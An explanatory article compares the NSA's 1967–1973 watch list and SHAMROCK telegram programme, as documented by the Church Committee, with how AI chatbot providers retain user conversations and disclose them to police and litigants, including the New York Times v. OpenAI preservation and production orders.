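# The NSA watch list of the 1960s and 1970s and the disclosure of AI chat logs to government agencies

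## What the NSA watch list was, and why it is compared with AI chat logs

Between 1967 and 1973 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, searched international messages for the names of Americans, many of them active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. The FBI supplied most of the roughly 1,200 American names on the NSA's lists in those years, not counting a separate list of suspected drug traffickers. The NSA sent the messages it found, or summaries of them, to the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the Defense Department. It had no warrants, and the public learned of the practice only in 1975, from a Senate inquiry.

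The companies that run AI chatbots, or providers, now hold a different store of private messages. They keep their users' conversations, scan them with software and pass some to the police. One case came to light in October 2026. According to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the safety systems of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, flagged a Florida woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, people then reviewed the conversation, and the matter went to law enforcement. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reported that the woman faced a second-degree felony charge.

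Whether the watch list is any guide to the disclosure of AI chat logs depends on how each of them works. The most important detail is where the names on the list came from, and popular accounts tend to be unclear about it.

### NSA and the Church Committee

President Harry Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a Top Secret directive, to protect the government's own communications and to draw intelligence from foreign ones. Few Americans had heard of it, although an outline by Schwarz (1975), the chief counsel of the Senate inquiry, described it as by far the largest intelligence organisation in the country, with a budget well over $1 billion.

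Most of what the public knows about the watch list comes from that inquiry. The Church Committee, a select committee of eleven senators chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to create it, a month after the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the investigation involved about 800 witnesses, 110,000 documents and, at its peak, a staff of 150.

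On 29 October 1975 the committee questioned NSA's director, Lieutenant General Lew Allen, in public. No NSA official had testified at an open Senate hearing before. The transcript, in the Church Committee's *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights* (1976), opens with a disagreement between Church and the committee's vice-chairman, John Tower of Texas. Tower thought an open hearing would endanger a fragile source of intelligence. He also thought NSA was the wrong target because it had acted on orders, and that why names went onto the list mattered more than what NSA did with them afterwards. The committee voted against him on the first objection. The second is a fair point about where to look for the fault, and it also applies to chat logs.

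Church complained that no statute established NSA or defined what it was allowed to do. Allen replied, in effect, that Congress had not ignored the agency. A 1959 act helped it keep its work secret, a 1964 act governed the vetting of its staff, and Congress funded it every year. But these laws did not settle whose messages NSA could search for. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), NSA's general counsel agreed that no statute controlled or limited its interception work. The general counsel also held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when NSA intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

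That left the secret directives, but neither Truman's nor the later one from the National Security Council defined "foreign communications". NSA took the phrase to cover any message with at least one end abroad, so a telegram from an American in Chicago to an American in Paris could qualify. A separate directive from the Director of Central Intelligence excluded messages between Americans. Allen testified that NSA had usually applied this exclusion, but not in the watch-list work.

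### How the watch list worked

An NSA watch list was a list of names, places and subjects used to pick useful messages out of a large volume of traffic. NSA collected everything that passed over an international link, such as a radio circuit, and compared it with the lists. An analyst read the messages that matched and judged whether they met the requesting agency's stated interest. If they did, NSA sent that agency the text or a summary, a step known as dissemination. NSA could also run the lists against copies of international telegrams that telegraph companies handed over under a programme called SHAMROCK.

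The method itself was not irregular, and most names on the lists were always foreign. In the 1960s, other agencies began submitting American names, occasionally at first and systematically from 1967.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | The FBI gave NSA the names of Americans and American firms that had dealings with Cuba. The Secret Service asked it to look for threats to the President. |
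| 20 October 1967 | The Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked NSA for any sign that foreign governments controlled or influenced American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. Several agencies then sent in American names. |
| 1 July 1969 | NSA issued a charter for this work under the codename MINARET. |
| Autumn 1973 | NSA ended the watch-list work on Americans, after its new director and the Attorney General had both raised doubts about it. |
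| 29 October 1975 | Allen described the watch list at the Church Committee's public hearing. |

The codename MINARET dates only from 1969 and covered the part of the work that concerned Americans and civil disturbances, though writers often use it for the whole affair. The 1969 charter made the handling of names more orderly by requiring agencies to submit them in writing. It also made the work more secret, since NSA told its staff to restrict knowledge of its role and keep its name off the reports. A separate list of suspected drug traffickers, with about 450 American names, ran from 1970 to 1973 for the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs.

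The FBI and other agencies chose the people on the watch list, for their own reasons, and gave NSA the names. NSA did not draw up the list by reading messages and picking out the authors of suspicious ones. It searched for the names in traffic that, with one exception, it was collecting anyway. Allen told the Church Committee that NSA scanned communications "already intercepted for other purposes", and the committee accepted this after examining the records.

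NSA itself contributed a small share of the American names, and its analysts added aliases and addresses for people already on the list. In 1970 it also began to monitor telephone links between the United States and South America that it had not covered before, at the request of the narcotics bureau. The bureau believed that drug dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in New York, which it thought it could not legally tap.

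Part of the confusion may come from files, separate from the watch list, that NSA kept on about 75,000 Americans until 1974. The most common reason for opening a file was probably that the person's name had appeared in an intercepted message, so these files do fit the picture of a list that grows out of surveillance. The Church Committee treated them separately from the watch list, as a by-product of foreign intelligence work that became dangerous when CIA employees searched them without supervision.

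NSA had not tapped any channel solely to get the messages of Americans on the watch list, but that does not excuse the list, and the Church Committee remarked that it was of little comfort to the people concerned. A message could sit unread in a mass of traffic until somebody decided to look for its sender, so whether it was read depended mostly on the test for naming a person. In its general findings on domestic intelligence, the committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that the absence of precise standards had contributed to the investigation of many people whom nobody suspected of a crime. That finding covers the FBI, the CIA and the Army as well as NSA, and the watch list was one of its examples.

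### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the stored text of a user's conversation with a chatbot, along with the attached account data. The text, or content, is everything the user typed or uploaded and everything the chatbot produced in reply. Account data, which identifies the user and records their use of the service, commonly includes a name, an email address or telephone number, payment details, session times and the internet addresses from which the user connected.

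If a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his wife, his question and the reply are content. Account data would show that the account is his and that he opened it at one in the morning from a hotel's network. An investigator could infer something from the hotel and the hour, but would need the content to know what the man was thinking about.

People share such things with chatbots all the time. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) lists personal questions, legal worries, health concerns and emotional support among the common uses, and notes that the exchanges can feel private even though others may be able to access them. Parents under stress are especially likely to confide family struggles, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). The Florida woman had reportedly treated Claude as a diary. People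 are presumably this candid largely because no other person is in the conversation to be shocked or to repeat it.

A chat log can expose more than the messages NSA reported on, because a chatbot user may write down a thought that he would never send to anybody. The NSA messages were written to other people. They included an activist's invitations to speakers for a rally and a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia, and the Church Committee found most of the material to be personal or already public. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* count of at least twelve American cases in two years that involved chat histories, along with experts' view that these histories show thought and intent with unusual clarity. The count is small, but it covers only the cases the newspaper identified. However, people also use chatbots to write fiction, vent and try out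 ideas they do not hold, so a clear statement in a log is not always sincere.

Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the *Post* calling the chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". The *Post* noted that both law enforcement and opponents in civil suits can seek this data. Both seek it mainly with two legal instruments.

A warrant is a judge's written permission to search. To get one, the police must swear to facts that establish probable cause, which means a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what they may search and take.

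A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony. A prosecutor, a grand jury, some government agencies or a lawyer in a civil suit can usually issue one without a judge's approval. The material generally only has to be relevant to the investigation or case, and the recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. In the United States, police generally must meet a higher legal standard to obtain the content of messages than to obtain account data.

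A provider can also give a conversation to the police without either instrument if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Florida disclosure appears to have been made for this reason.

### The comparison in five parts

The NSA's programme and the handling of chat logs both involve the same five operations: storing messages, singling out a person or conversation, disclosing the material to an agency, using it, and checking that the other four were done properly. With the watch list, agencies singled people out by no precise standard, and nobody outside the government could object. The question is whether that failure could recur at any of the five.

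| Part | NSA watch list | AI chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | NSA intercepted international traffic and received copies of telegrams. | Providers keep the conversations that users have with their chatbots. |
| Singling out | Other agencies named people, and NSA searched for them. | Software flags conversations for human review. Police and litigants also ask for particular users' logs. |
| Disclosing | NSA sent reports in secret to agencies that had asked. | Providers answer warrants and subpoenas, and sometimes approach the police themselves. |
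| Using | Agencies used the reports as background and for leads. NSA forbade their use as evidence. | Police can act on a log at once, and lawyers can present it in court. |
| Checking | No court had ruled on the list when the Senate exposed it. | A judge must approve some disclosures beforehand. Others reach a judge later or never. |

The NSA started with the names on its watch list and searched for messages related to them. An AI provider's flagging software works in the opposite order, starting with a suspicious message and leading to the person who wrote it. The mistaken idea that the NSA got its names from suspicious messages is therefore fairly close to how this software works. When the police come to a provider with a suspect already in mind, the order is the same as it was in 1967.

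Reading messages also takes less human labor now. NSA's machines could match a name, but an analyst had to read the message to learn what it was about. A 2026 article in Just Security argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would expand what the government can do with the Americans' communications it already holds and would erode the rules meant to constrain it. The article concerns foreign intelligence collections, not providers' logs. But software that can sort messages by meaning removes a practical limit, the need for an analyst to read each one, that once protected people even when no rule did.

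Unlike the watch list, AI chat logs are held by a private company, which also chooses which chats to flag when it does the flagging. A company has no evident reason to share the FBI's interest in antiwar activists, but it faces other pressures. Tech Times UK describes mounting legal battles over whether AI firms do too much or too little to prevent violence. Private custody also does not necessarily keep the government out, since private companies first held the telegrams collected in SHAMROCK.

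The other difference is that a court can review the disclosure or use of a chat log. When a 1973 criminal case could have brought the watch list before a judge, the government moved to drop the prosecution rather than reveal the details. A judge can refuse a warrant for a chat log, and a defendant can contest the log at trial. But when a provider decides for itself that a conversation is dangerous and calls the police, no judge has to approve the disclosure first.

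## How the messages came to be stored: telegraph companies then, AI providers now

NSA got some of the messages it searched from telegraph companies, which gave the government copies of international telegrams for almost thirty years under an arrangement the Army made with them in August 1945. AI providers accumulate private messages without any such arrangement, because storing conversations is part of their service. In both cases, customers have little idea how long their messages are kept or how easily someone could search them.

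### How SHAMROCK began

During the Second World War, censorship law gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and the censors passed copies of useful foreign messages to military intelligence. That access was due to end with the war, but the Army wanted to keep the part that concerned foreign governments. On 18 August 1945, it sent two representatives of its Signal Security Agency, a forerunner of NSA, to New York to ask the telegraph companies for help. The Church Committee reconstructed what followed, largely from the Army's letters and memoranda.

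An official at ITT refused outright. A vice-president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. On 21 August the two men went back to ITT and suggested to a vice-president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. The president of RCA was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

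The executives had consulted their lawyers during those few days, who all advised them not to take part. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who transmitted a foreign message to reveal its contents, or even its existence. The chief lawyers of the Army and the Navy had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted that these would hold up in a civil court. They also feared the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor breaches of the regulations and might expose a major one.

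It is unclear whether the companies ever got the ruling they wanted. The committee found no document in which Attorney General Tom Clark gave them his assurance in 1945. It inferred that they had received some assurance because ITT and Western Union were taking part by 1 September and RCA by 9 October. In March 1946, an Army letter still described the operation's legality as not established and Western Union and RCA as having put themselves in "precarious positions". Only two or three people in each company knew about the operation.

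By 1947 the companies wanted more protection, from the President as well as from the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense. On 16 December Defense Secretary James Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA. He told them that he was speaking for President Truman, that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution in the federal courts. He added that he could not bind his successors. Western Union's executives heard about the meeting the following month.

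Such an assurance protected the companies from prosecution but did not make the practice legal. In June 1948, Forrestal's office tried to legalize it through an amendment letting agencies chosen by the President obtain the radio and wire messages of foreign governments. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let the chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told him that the department did not want the matter aired on the Senate floor so late in the session. The bill apparently went no further.

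The amendment would have authorised SHAMROCK only as the Army first conceived it, for the messages of foreign governments, and not for a search for the telegrams of American protesters. Still, a public debate in 1948 might have forced somebody to put the limit in writing. Instead, the companies sought another private assurance in 1949. The new Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, told them that the President and the Attorney General had approved, and there is no evidence that they ever asked again.

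### From paper tape to magnetic tape

The three companies handed over their traffic in different ways. RCA rejected Army proposals to tap its overseas lines and to have RCA employees pick out the wanted messages. It agreed to supply paper tapes of all its international messages, which Army personnel would sort by hand in an office on its premises. A former RCA official testified that the Army was to take only certain foreign traffic, but nobody had put this in writing. ITT also gave access to all its international messages. Western Union gave much less. Its employees in New York microfilmed the messages, and an NSA courier collected the film at about four in the morning.

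For most of the 1950s, the physical form of this material gave Americans some protection. A former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles of punched tape", and several witnesses told the committee that the volume would probably have prevented NSA from selecting messages by content.

RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in the early 1960s. NSA borrowed the tapes, copied them and returned them, on the same day if possible, and by 1964 its computers could sort RCA's traffic electronically. ITT also switched to tape around the middle of the decade. NSA could now search the telegrams for the names on its watch lists, including those of Americans. The companies had switched to tape for their own business reasons. Nobody had renegotiated their arrangement with NSA, but the switch made it far more intrusive.

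The daily trips between New York and NSA's headquarters in Maryland were inconvenient, so in 1966 NSA asked the CIA for a closer place to copy the tapes. The CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, posing as a company that processed television tapes. It withdrew in 1973, when its general counsel became uneasy about CIA operations inside the United States, and NSA moved the copying to another Manhattan office.

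NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two or three years of SHAMROCK. That figure covers telegrams selected for any reason, not just those that matched an American name. Nobody could give the committee a total for the whole thirty years.

Officials also think of new uses for a store like this. In 1970 senior officials of the FBI, the CIA, NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discussed whether the FBI should take over SHAMROCK to learn more about domestic unrest. According to Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director at the time, the idea lapsed because the FBI did not want the responsibility and NSA did not want to endanger its relations with the companies. He did not mention any objection that the telegrams had been obtained for another purpose.

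### The question the companies did not ask

None of the company officials who spoke to the committee remembered anyone asking NSA how it used the telegrams, or whether it was reading those of American customers. The two NSA employees who had dealt with the companies confirmed this. They also said that NSA had never volunteered the information and that they had not known it themselves.

Continuing the arrangement is harder to excuse than the decision to start it in 1945, when executives at least saw a legal danger and tried to protect themselves from it. Their successors were mostly middle managers who inherited a routine, assumed that somebody had checked it, and continued it. None of the companies could find a record of any agreement with NSA. Employees of RCA and ITT in Washington thought they were supplying the FBI. The companies apparently believed that NSA extracted only foreign traffic,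 but by the mid-1960s RCA and ITT were giving it tapes of nearly all their international messages and could not know which messages it took.

Of the telegraph companies, Western Union came closest to questioning the arrangement. According to NSA's documents, a vice-president found the microfilm machine in the company's transmission room in February 1968, and the company's president told his staff to find out whose it was. The NSA courier said that he came from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement or what became of the film. A Western Union executive remembered a similar discovery in about 1965, after which he demanded a written request and NSA took the machine away instead. The documents do not support his account. NSA kept receiving the company's messages to one foreign country until 1972, when company officials again discovered the practice and stopped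 it.

The companies and NSA denied exchanging any money or favours. All three companies said they had cooperated out of patriotism, which may well be true and would help explain why they did not press for details.

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. NSA explained that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee was already at work, and its chairman read an account of the programme into the public record that November.

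### The telephone links to South America

SHAMROCK was already running when the watch lists grew, but the NSA began monitoring telephone calls to South America for the narcotics bureau, as a substitute for a wiretap on New York's public telephones.

In April 1970 John Ingersoll, the bureau's director, asked NSA for any intercepted information on illegal drug traffic and offered a list of names to search for. The bureau had information about calls from a booth in Grand Central Station. In September NSA began listening to the international circuits that carried them.

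The substitute was much broader than the wiretap would have been. A tap on a few booths would have caught only the people who used them, while the international circuits carried calls from cities all over the United States, because the telephone system routed most traffic for South America through New York. By 1973 NSA had monitored 19 such links from two listening stations. Operators at the main station, on the East Coast, sent fewer than a tenth of the calls they intercepted to headquarters, which passed on fewer than a tenth of those. Fewer than 1 in 100 intercepted calls therefore left NSA, but choosing them meant listening to many personal and business conversations.

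In October 1972 NSA asked the CIA to help because the operators at the East Coast station were young servicemen on short tours, and NSA did not want to trust them with the names of American suspects. Three months after the CIA began, its general counsel, Lawrence Houston, advised that passing the calls to the narcotics bureau might violate the same section of the Communications Act that had been an obstacle to SHAMROCK. He also concluded that the work served law enforcement, which the CIA's charter did not allow.

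The CIA stopped in February 1973 on the advice of a lawyer there who had correctly identified the legal problem, but NSA, which had started the monitoring, carried on until June. NSA officials testified that the CIA had given them a different reason, that it was worried about running an intercept station inside the United States. They said the CIA had mentioned the legal question only in passing, or not at all.

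NSA destroyed all its records of the drug work in late August or early September 1973, although it ordinarily kept material for five years or more. An official said there had seemed to be no point in keeping them. NSA kept listening to some of the same links for foreign intelligence until July 1975. Deleting old intercepts protects the people in them but also removes the evidence of what an agency did, and the same conflict later arose over chat logs.

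### What OpenAI keeps

AI companies store conversations for their own reasons, without the government having to persuade them. ChatGPT users expect to find their old chats when they return, and providers can use conversations to improve their models. Each provider sets its own retention rules, but in 2025 a court overrode those of OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT.

The main periods appear in two of the company's help pages, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

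| Kind of chat | How long OpenAI keeps it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved or archived | Until the user deletes it | An organisation's retention policy can remove chats from its own workspace. |
| Deleted by the user | It leaves the user's account at once. OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days. | OpenAI can keep it longer for security or legal obligations. Deletion also does not cover a chat that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. |
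| Temporary | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes | If the user saves the chat, the rules for saved chats apply. |

By default, therefore, the company keeps an ordinary chat indefinitely. Archiving a chat only moves it out of view and does not limit how long it is kept. To limit that period, a user has to delete the chat or choose a temporary chat in advance, and the company can still keep a copy for a month in either case.

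Training is separate from storage. OpenAI does not use a temporary chat to improve its models while it remains temporary. Once the user saves the chat, the account's general model-improvement setting determines whether OpenAI can use it that way. Opting out of training does not delete a chat, so it does not protect the log from a later demand.

The security exception presumably covers conversations that OpenAI's software has flagged as dangerous, which are also the ones the police are most likely to want. OpenAI may therefore keep those conversations longer than the ordinary 30 days.

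Organisations can get better terms than consumers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) described companies rushing to adopt "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses. It also noted that the consumer rules still apply to an employer's information when an employee puts a work question to a personal ChatGPT account.

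The history of SHAMROCK suggests that a chat's format matters nearly as much as how long the chat exists. In a July 2026 court filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, said that the company keeps new conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Compression makes it hard to search everybody's chats for a phrase, but users can still reopen old conversations, so OpenAI can evidently still find a chat by its account.

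In the 1950s, NSA had to go through everyone's telegrams to find one person's. A chat log, by contrast, is attached to an account from the start, so a named person's conversations are easy to retrieve. Searching all the logs by subject is harder, though perhaps not as hard as OpenAI has maintained. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, declared under oath that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers allege that he admitted otherwise when they questioned him in April 2026, and that OpenAI already held a searchable collection of 78 million de-identified conversations.

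### When a court stopped deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the chat logs because these might contain passages of their journalism that ChatGPT had reproduced. The logs also contained users' secrets, which did not interest the publishers.

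A party to an American lawsuit must normally keep evidence that may be relevant. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its logs. According to *Order* (Wang, 2025), magistrate judge Ona Wang at first refused to require "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI objected to a demand to keep everything, citing its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to deletion.

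By early May 2025, Wang had still not heard whether OpenAI would set the data aside voluntarily, and the publishers had supplied figures suggesting that the volume of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it on 26 June.

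While the order lasted, OpenAI was supposed to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, even though the users could no longer see them. These users were not parties to the case. Most had presumably never heard of it, and probably few of their conversations had anything to do with the Times.

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides signed and the court entered on 9 October. The chats already set aside remained in storage, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to a 22 October update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the remaining material dates from April to September 2025. The range probably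 starts in April because chats awaiting deletion when the order arrived could be up to 30 days old.

One clause of the agreement more closely resembles the watch list. The publishers gave OpenAI a list of internet domains, mostly those of small news sites, and OpenAI searched for accounts associated with them. It agreed to go on preserving those accounts' logs, wherever the users were. A company was therefore keeping particular people's messages because an outside party had supplied names. But the list is attached to a public court order, and the clause required OpenAI only to keep the logs, not to hand them over. Police have a separate procedure for asking a provider to preserve an account.

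### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to examine some of the preserved logs, and first asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, about 0.5 per cent of the conversations it had preserved, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the sample excluded business and education customers and those who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface.

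OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample and proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In a letter to the court dated 14 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google turn over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even with restrictions on who could read them. This is a good argument as far as the users are concerned, because nearly all of them had no part in the dispute and a search would have exposed fewer of their conversations.

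The publishers had reason not to rely on a search run by their opponent, and Wang ordered full production that November. She held that the law did not require her to choose the least burdensome method. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. According to The AI Report, he reasoned that users had submitted their communications voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's ownership of the logs. Many users would be surprised that typing a question into a chatbot had weakened their claim to keep it private. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million logs to the authors suing it in a related class action (OpenAI, 2025).

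The court did impose safeguards. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, a report on the January ruling, relayed OpenAI's statement that the publishers could search the data but not copy or print anything that was not directly relevant. OpenAI's December 2025 version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. The two versions show how hard it is to conceal who is speaking in a private conversation while keeping the text useful to others.

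On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Other providers hold similar logs and face similar requests. Microsoft, a co-defendant, agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot chatbot. According to OpenAI's letter, Anthropic offered 5 million prompt-response pairs in a separate copyright case without filtering them for relevance.

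The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the original preservation order. In their motion for sanctions of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. They also allege that it had deleted billions of chats since the Times sued and compressed tens of billions more. At a hearing in February, Wang had said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI rejected the accusations in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quoted the company's complaint that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case".

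If the publishers are right, some users' chats were deleted while a court order forbade it. That would have harmed the lawsuit, though it would have helped protect those users' privacy. It would also mean that no one could reliably tell from OpenAI's deletion policy or the court's order what had happened to a particular chat. On 2 November 2026 the lawsuit was still undecided, and the parties were awaiting a ruling on whether it could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

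### A telegraph company in 1945 and a provider today

The clearest difference is that OpenAI resisted publicly, whereas the telegraph companies overrode their lawyers in private and accepted assurances that their customers could not know about. OpenAI objected to the orders, took its objections to a higher judge and told its users what was happening. Dane Stuckey of OpenAI wrote that the company was complying because the law required it to, but was challenging the demand because it did not meet OpenAI's privacy standards.

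But OpenAI had its own reasons to resist. The logs might help the publishers win a very large copyright case, so resisting protected the company as well as its users. The telegraph companies had nothing comparable at stake in 1945, when their own government, just after a war, asked them for messages they understood to be those of foreign powers. OpenAI's conduct towards the Times is weak evidence of how a provider would respond to a similar quiet request, where it would gain nothing by refusing and might lose the government's goodwill.

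A provider also has more control over its position than a telegraph company had. RCA had to handle a telegram's text to carry it. A provider has to process a conversation too, but it decides whether to keep the text for a day, a month or as long as the account exists. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, objected that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with. This is a little unfair, since many users want their old chats, but the publishers' sample could reach back to December 2022 only because OpenAI had kept the conversations.

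NSA needed a steady supply of tapes, with couriers and an office in Manhattan, to follow the messages Americans were sending abroad. When an AI provider already holds years of a person's chats, a single order can cover everything that person has typed since opening the account, including conversations from long before anyone took an interest in them.

The telegraph companies' worst failure was not finding out what NSA did with the messages. In the Times case, everyone knew the publishers' purpose, and a judge, with an opponent willing to argue, set written limits in advance on what they could copy. When a provider gives a conversation to an agency without a court order, the provider itself has to ask why the agency wants it and what will happen to it afterwards.

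## How Americans were put on the watch list, and what standards applied

NSA seldom asked other agencies why they wanted to read a particular American's messages, just as the telegraph companies did not ask NSA what it did with their customers' messages. An agency sent a name and a general subject, and NSA searched for the name. The requesting agency was responsible for having a good reason. The Church Committee's records show that NSA did have procedures and even a few rules, but it is less clear whether any of them could have kept an innocent person off the list.

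### The Army's cable of October 1967

In the autumn of 1967, the White House, the FBI and the Attorney General were pressing for information about riots and antiwar protests. In response, the Army set up a civil disturbance unit under its intelligence chief, General William Yarborough. On 20 October, Yarborough cabled NSA's director, General Marshall Carter, to ask "on a continuing basis" for any information about foreign influence on the disturbances.

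The Church Committee printed Yarborough's four requests in its staff report on NSA. He wanted signs that foreign governments or their agents were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations, or trying to. He also wanted to know which foreign agencies were doing so, and what instructions or advice they gave. The remaining request was much looser, and asked for the identities of people and organisations in the United States "in contact with agents of foreign governments". Yarborough did not say that the contact had to be important, so the request could cover people who dealt with foreign officials over visas, trade or conference invitations.

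He also did not say which groups interested him, or whether NSA should search for particular Americans. A senior NSA official told the committee that a request for information on civil disturbances or political activities was "unprecedented".

Carter agreed the next day. (Allen, NSA's director in 1975, testified that the reply went out the same day as the request, but the Church Committee's list of exhibits dates it 21 October.) Carter told Yarborough that NSA was "concentrating additional and continuing effort" on the request. He sent the same cable to Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, and to the members of the US Intelligence Board, which advised Helms on what NSA should collect. The FBI, the CIA and the State, Treasury and Defense departments had seats on the board. Carter did not ask for the board's approval.

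### Who sent the names

The agencies then sent names directly to NSA. Until 1969 some arrived by secure telephone or word of mouth, although NSA maintained that agencies normally confirmed these in writing.

| Agency | American names | Whom it was looking for |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | About 950 | "Extremists", people and groups active in civil disturbances, and terrorists |
| Secret Service | About 180 | People and groups in the antiwar and civil rights movements |
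| CIA | About 30 | Alleged radicals with some foreign connection |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | People who travelled to North Vietnam |
| Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence offices | A small number | Not stated |
| NSA | 50 to 75 | Mostly officers of listed groups, and groups linked to listed people |
| Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs (separate list) | About 450 | Suspected drug traffickers |

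According to NSA's internal history, quoted in Mirski (2013), the FBI was "the prime source of names". In a memorandum to NSA, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover explained part of the bureau's interest. He argued that both white and black "racial extremists" wanted to destroy the American form of government, which made them "natural allies of foreign enemies of the United States". He added that foreigners were already giving them money or propaganda, and asked for all information on such ties. This argument applied to everyone the FBI called an extremist, so NSA could accept it without seeing evidence about any particular person.

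The Secret Service had a more obvious reason to ask for help, four years after President Kennedy's assassination. Allen told the Church Committee that the Secret Service's lists contained people it believed might threaten those it protected. But the Secret Service gave the committee's staff a weaker reason for the names it began to send after Yarborough's cable. It thought these people might take part in demonstrations that could endanger officials, though it did not consider the people themselves a direct threat. By that reasoning, anyone who regularly went to protests could be put on the list.

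The CIA asked NSA about Americans involved in radical student, racial or antiwar activity who had "some foreign connection". Living or travelling abroad, or attending an international conference, could count as a connection. According to Book II of the Church Committee's report, the CIA wanted everything NSA had on these people "regardless of how innocuous it may seem".

Unlike the other names, the Defense Intelligence Agency's 20 were chosen on the basis of a fact that could be checked, whether the person had travelled to North Vietnam. Making the trip didn't show that someone had done anything wrong, but using it as the test kept the agency's list short.

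At the hearing, Allen said that NSA's analysts had only added aliases, addresses and similar details to help find people already on the list. He confirmed to Senator Gary Hart that NSA had generated no new names or organisations itself. A week later, after reviewing the transcript, NSA wrote to the committee that it had added 50 to 75 names. Usually it had added an executive officer of a listed organisation, or an organisation associated with a listed person. NSA called this "amplification", but unlike adding an alias, it meant choosing new targets, even if NSA did so to carry out another agency's request.

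### Adding up the figures

The civil disturbance entries in the table add up to between 1,230 and 1,255, not counting the few names from the armed services, while the committee's total is about 1,200. The gap may come from rounding or from double counting, since the committee found considerable overlap among the agencies' submissions. Allen gave a slightly higher figure for the FBI, a maximum of about 1,000. Some of the names belonged to organisations, so the usual phrase "1,200 Americans" is slightly inaccurate.

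The total of 1,650 includes the 450 names on the drug list. Senator Robert Morgan added up the numbers at the hearing, and Allen agreed with the total. The 1,600 targets in the National Security Archive's *FOIA Request Filed for National Security Agency Watch List* (2013) are presumably the same total, rounded. The Archive is an independent research organisation at George Washington University that asks the government to release secret documents.

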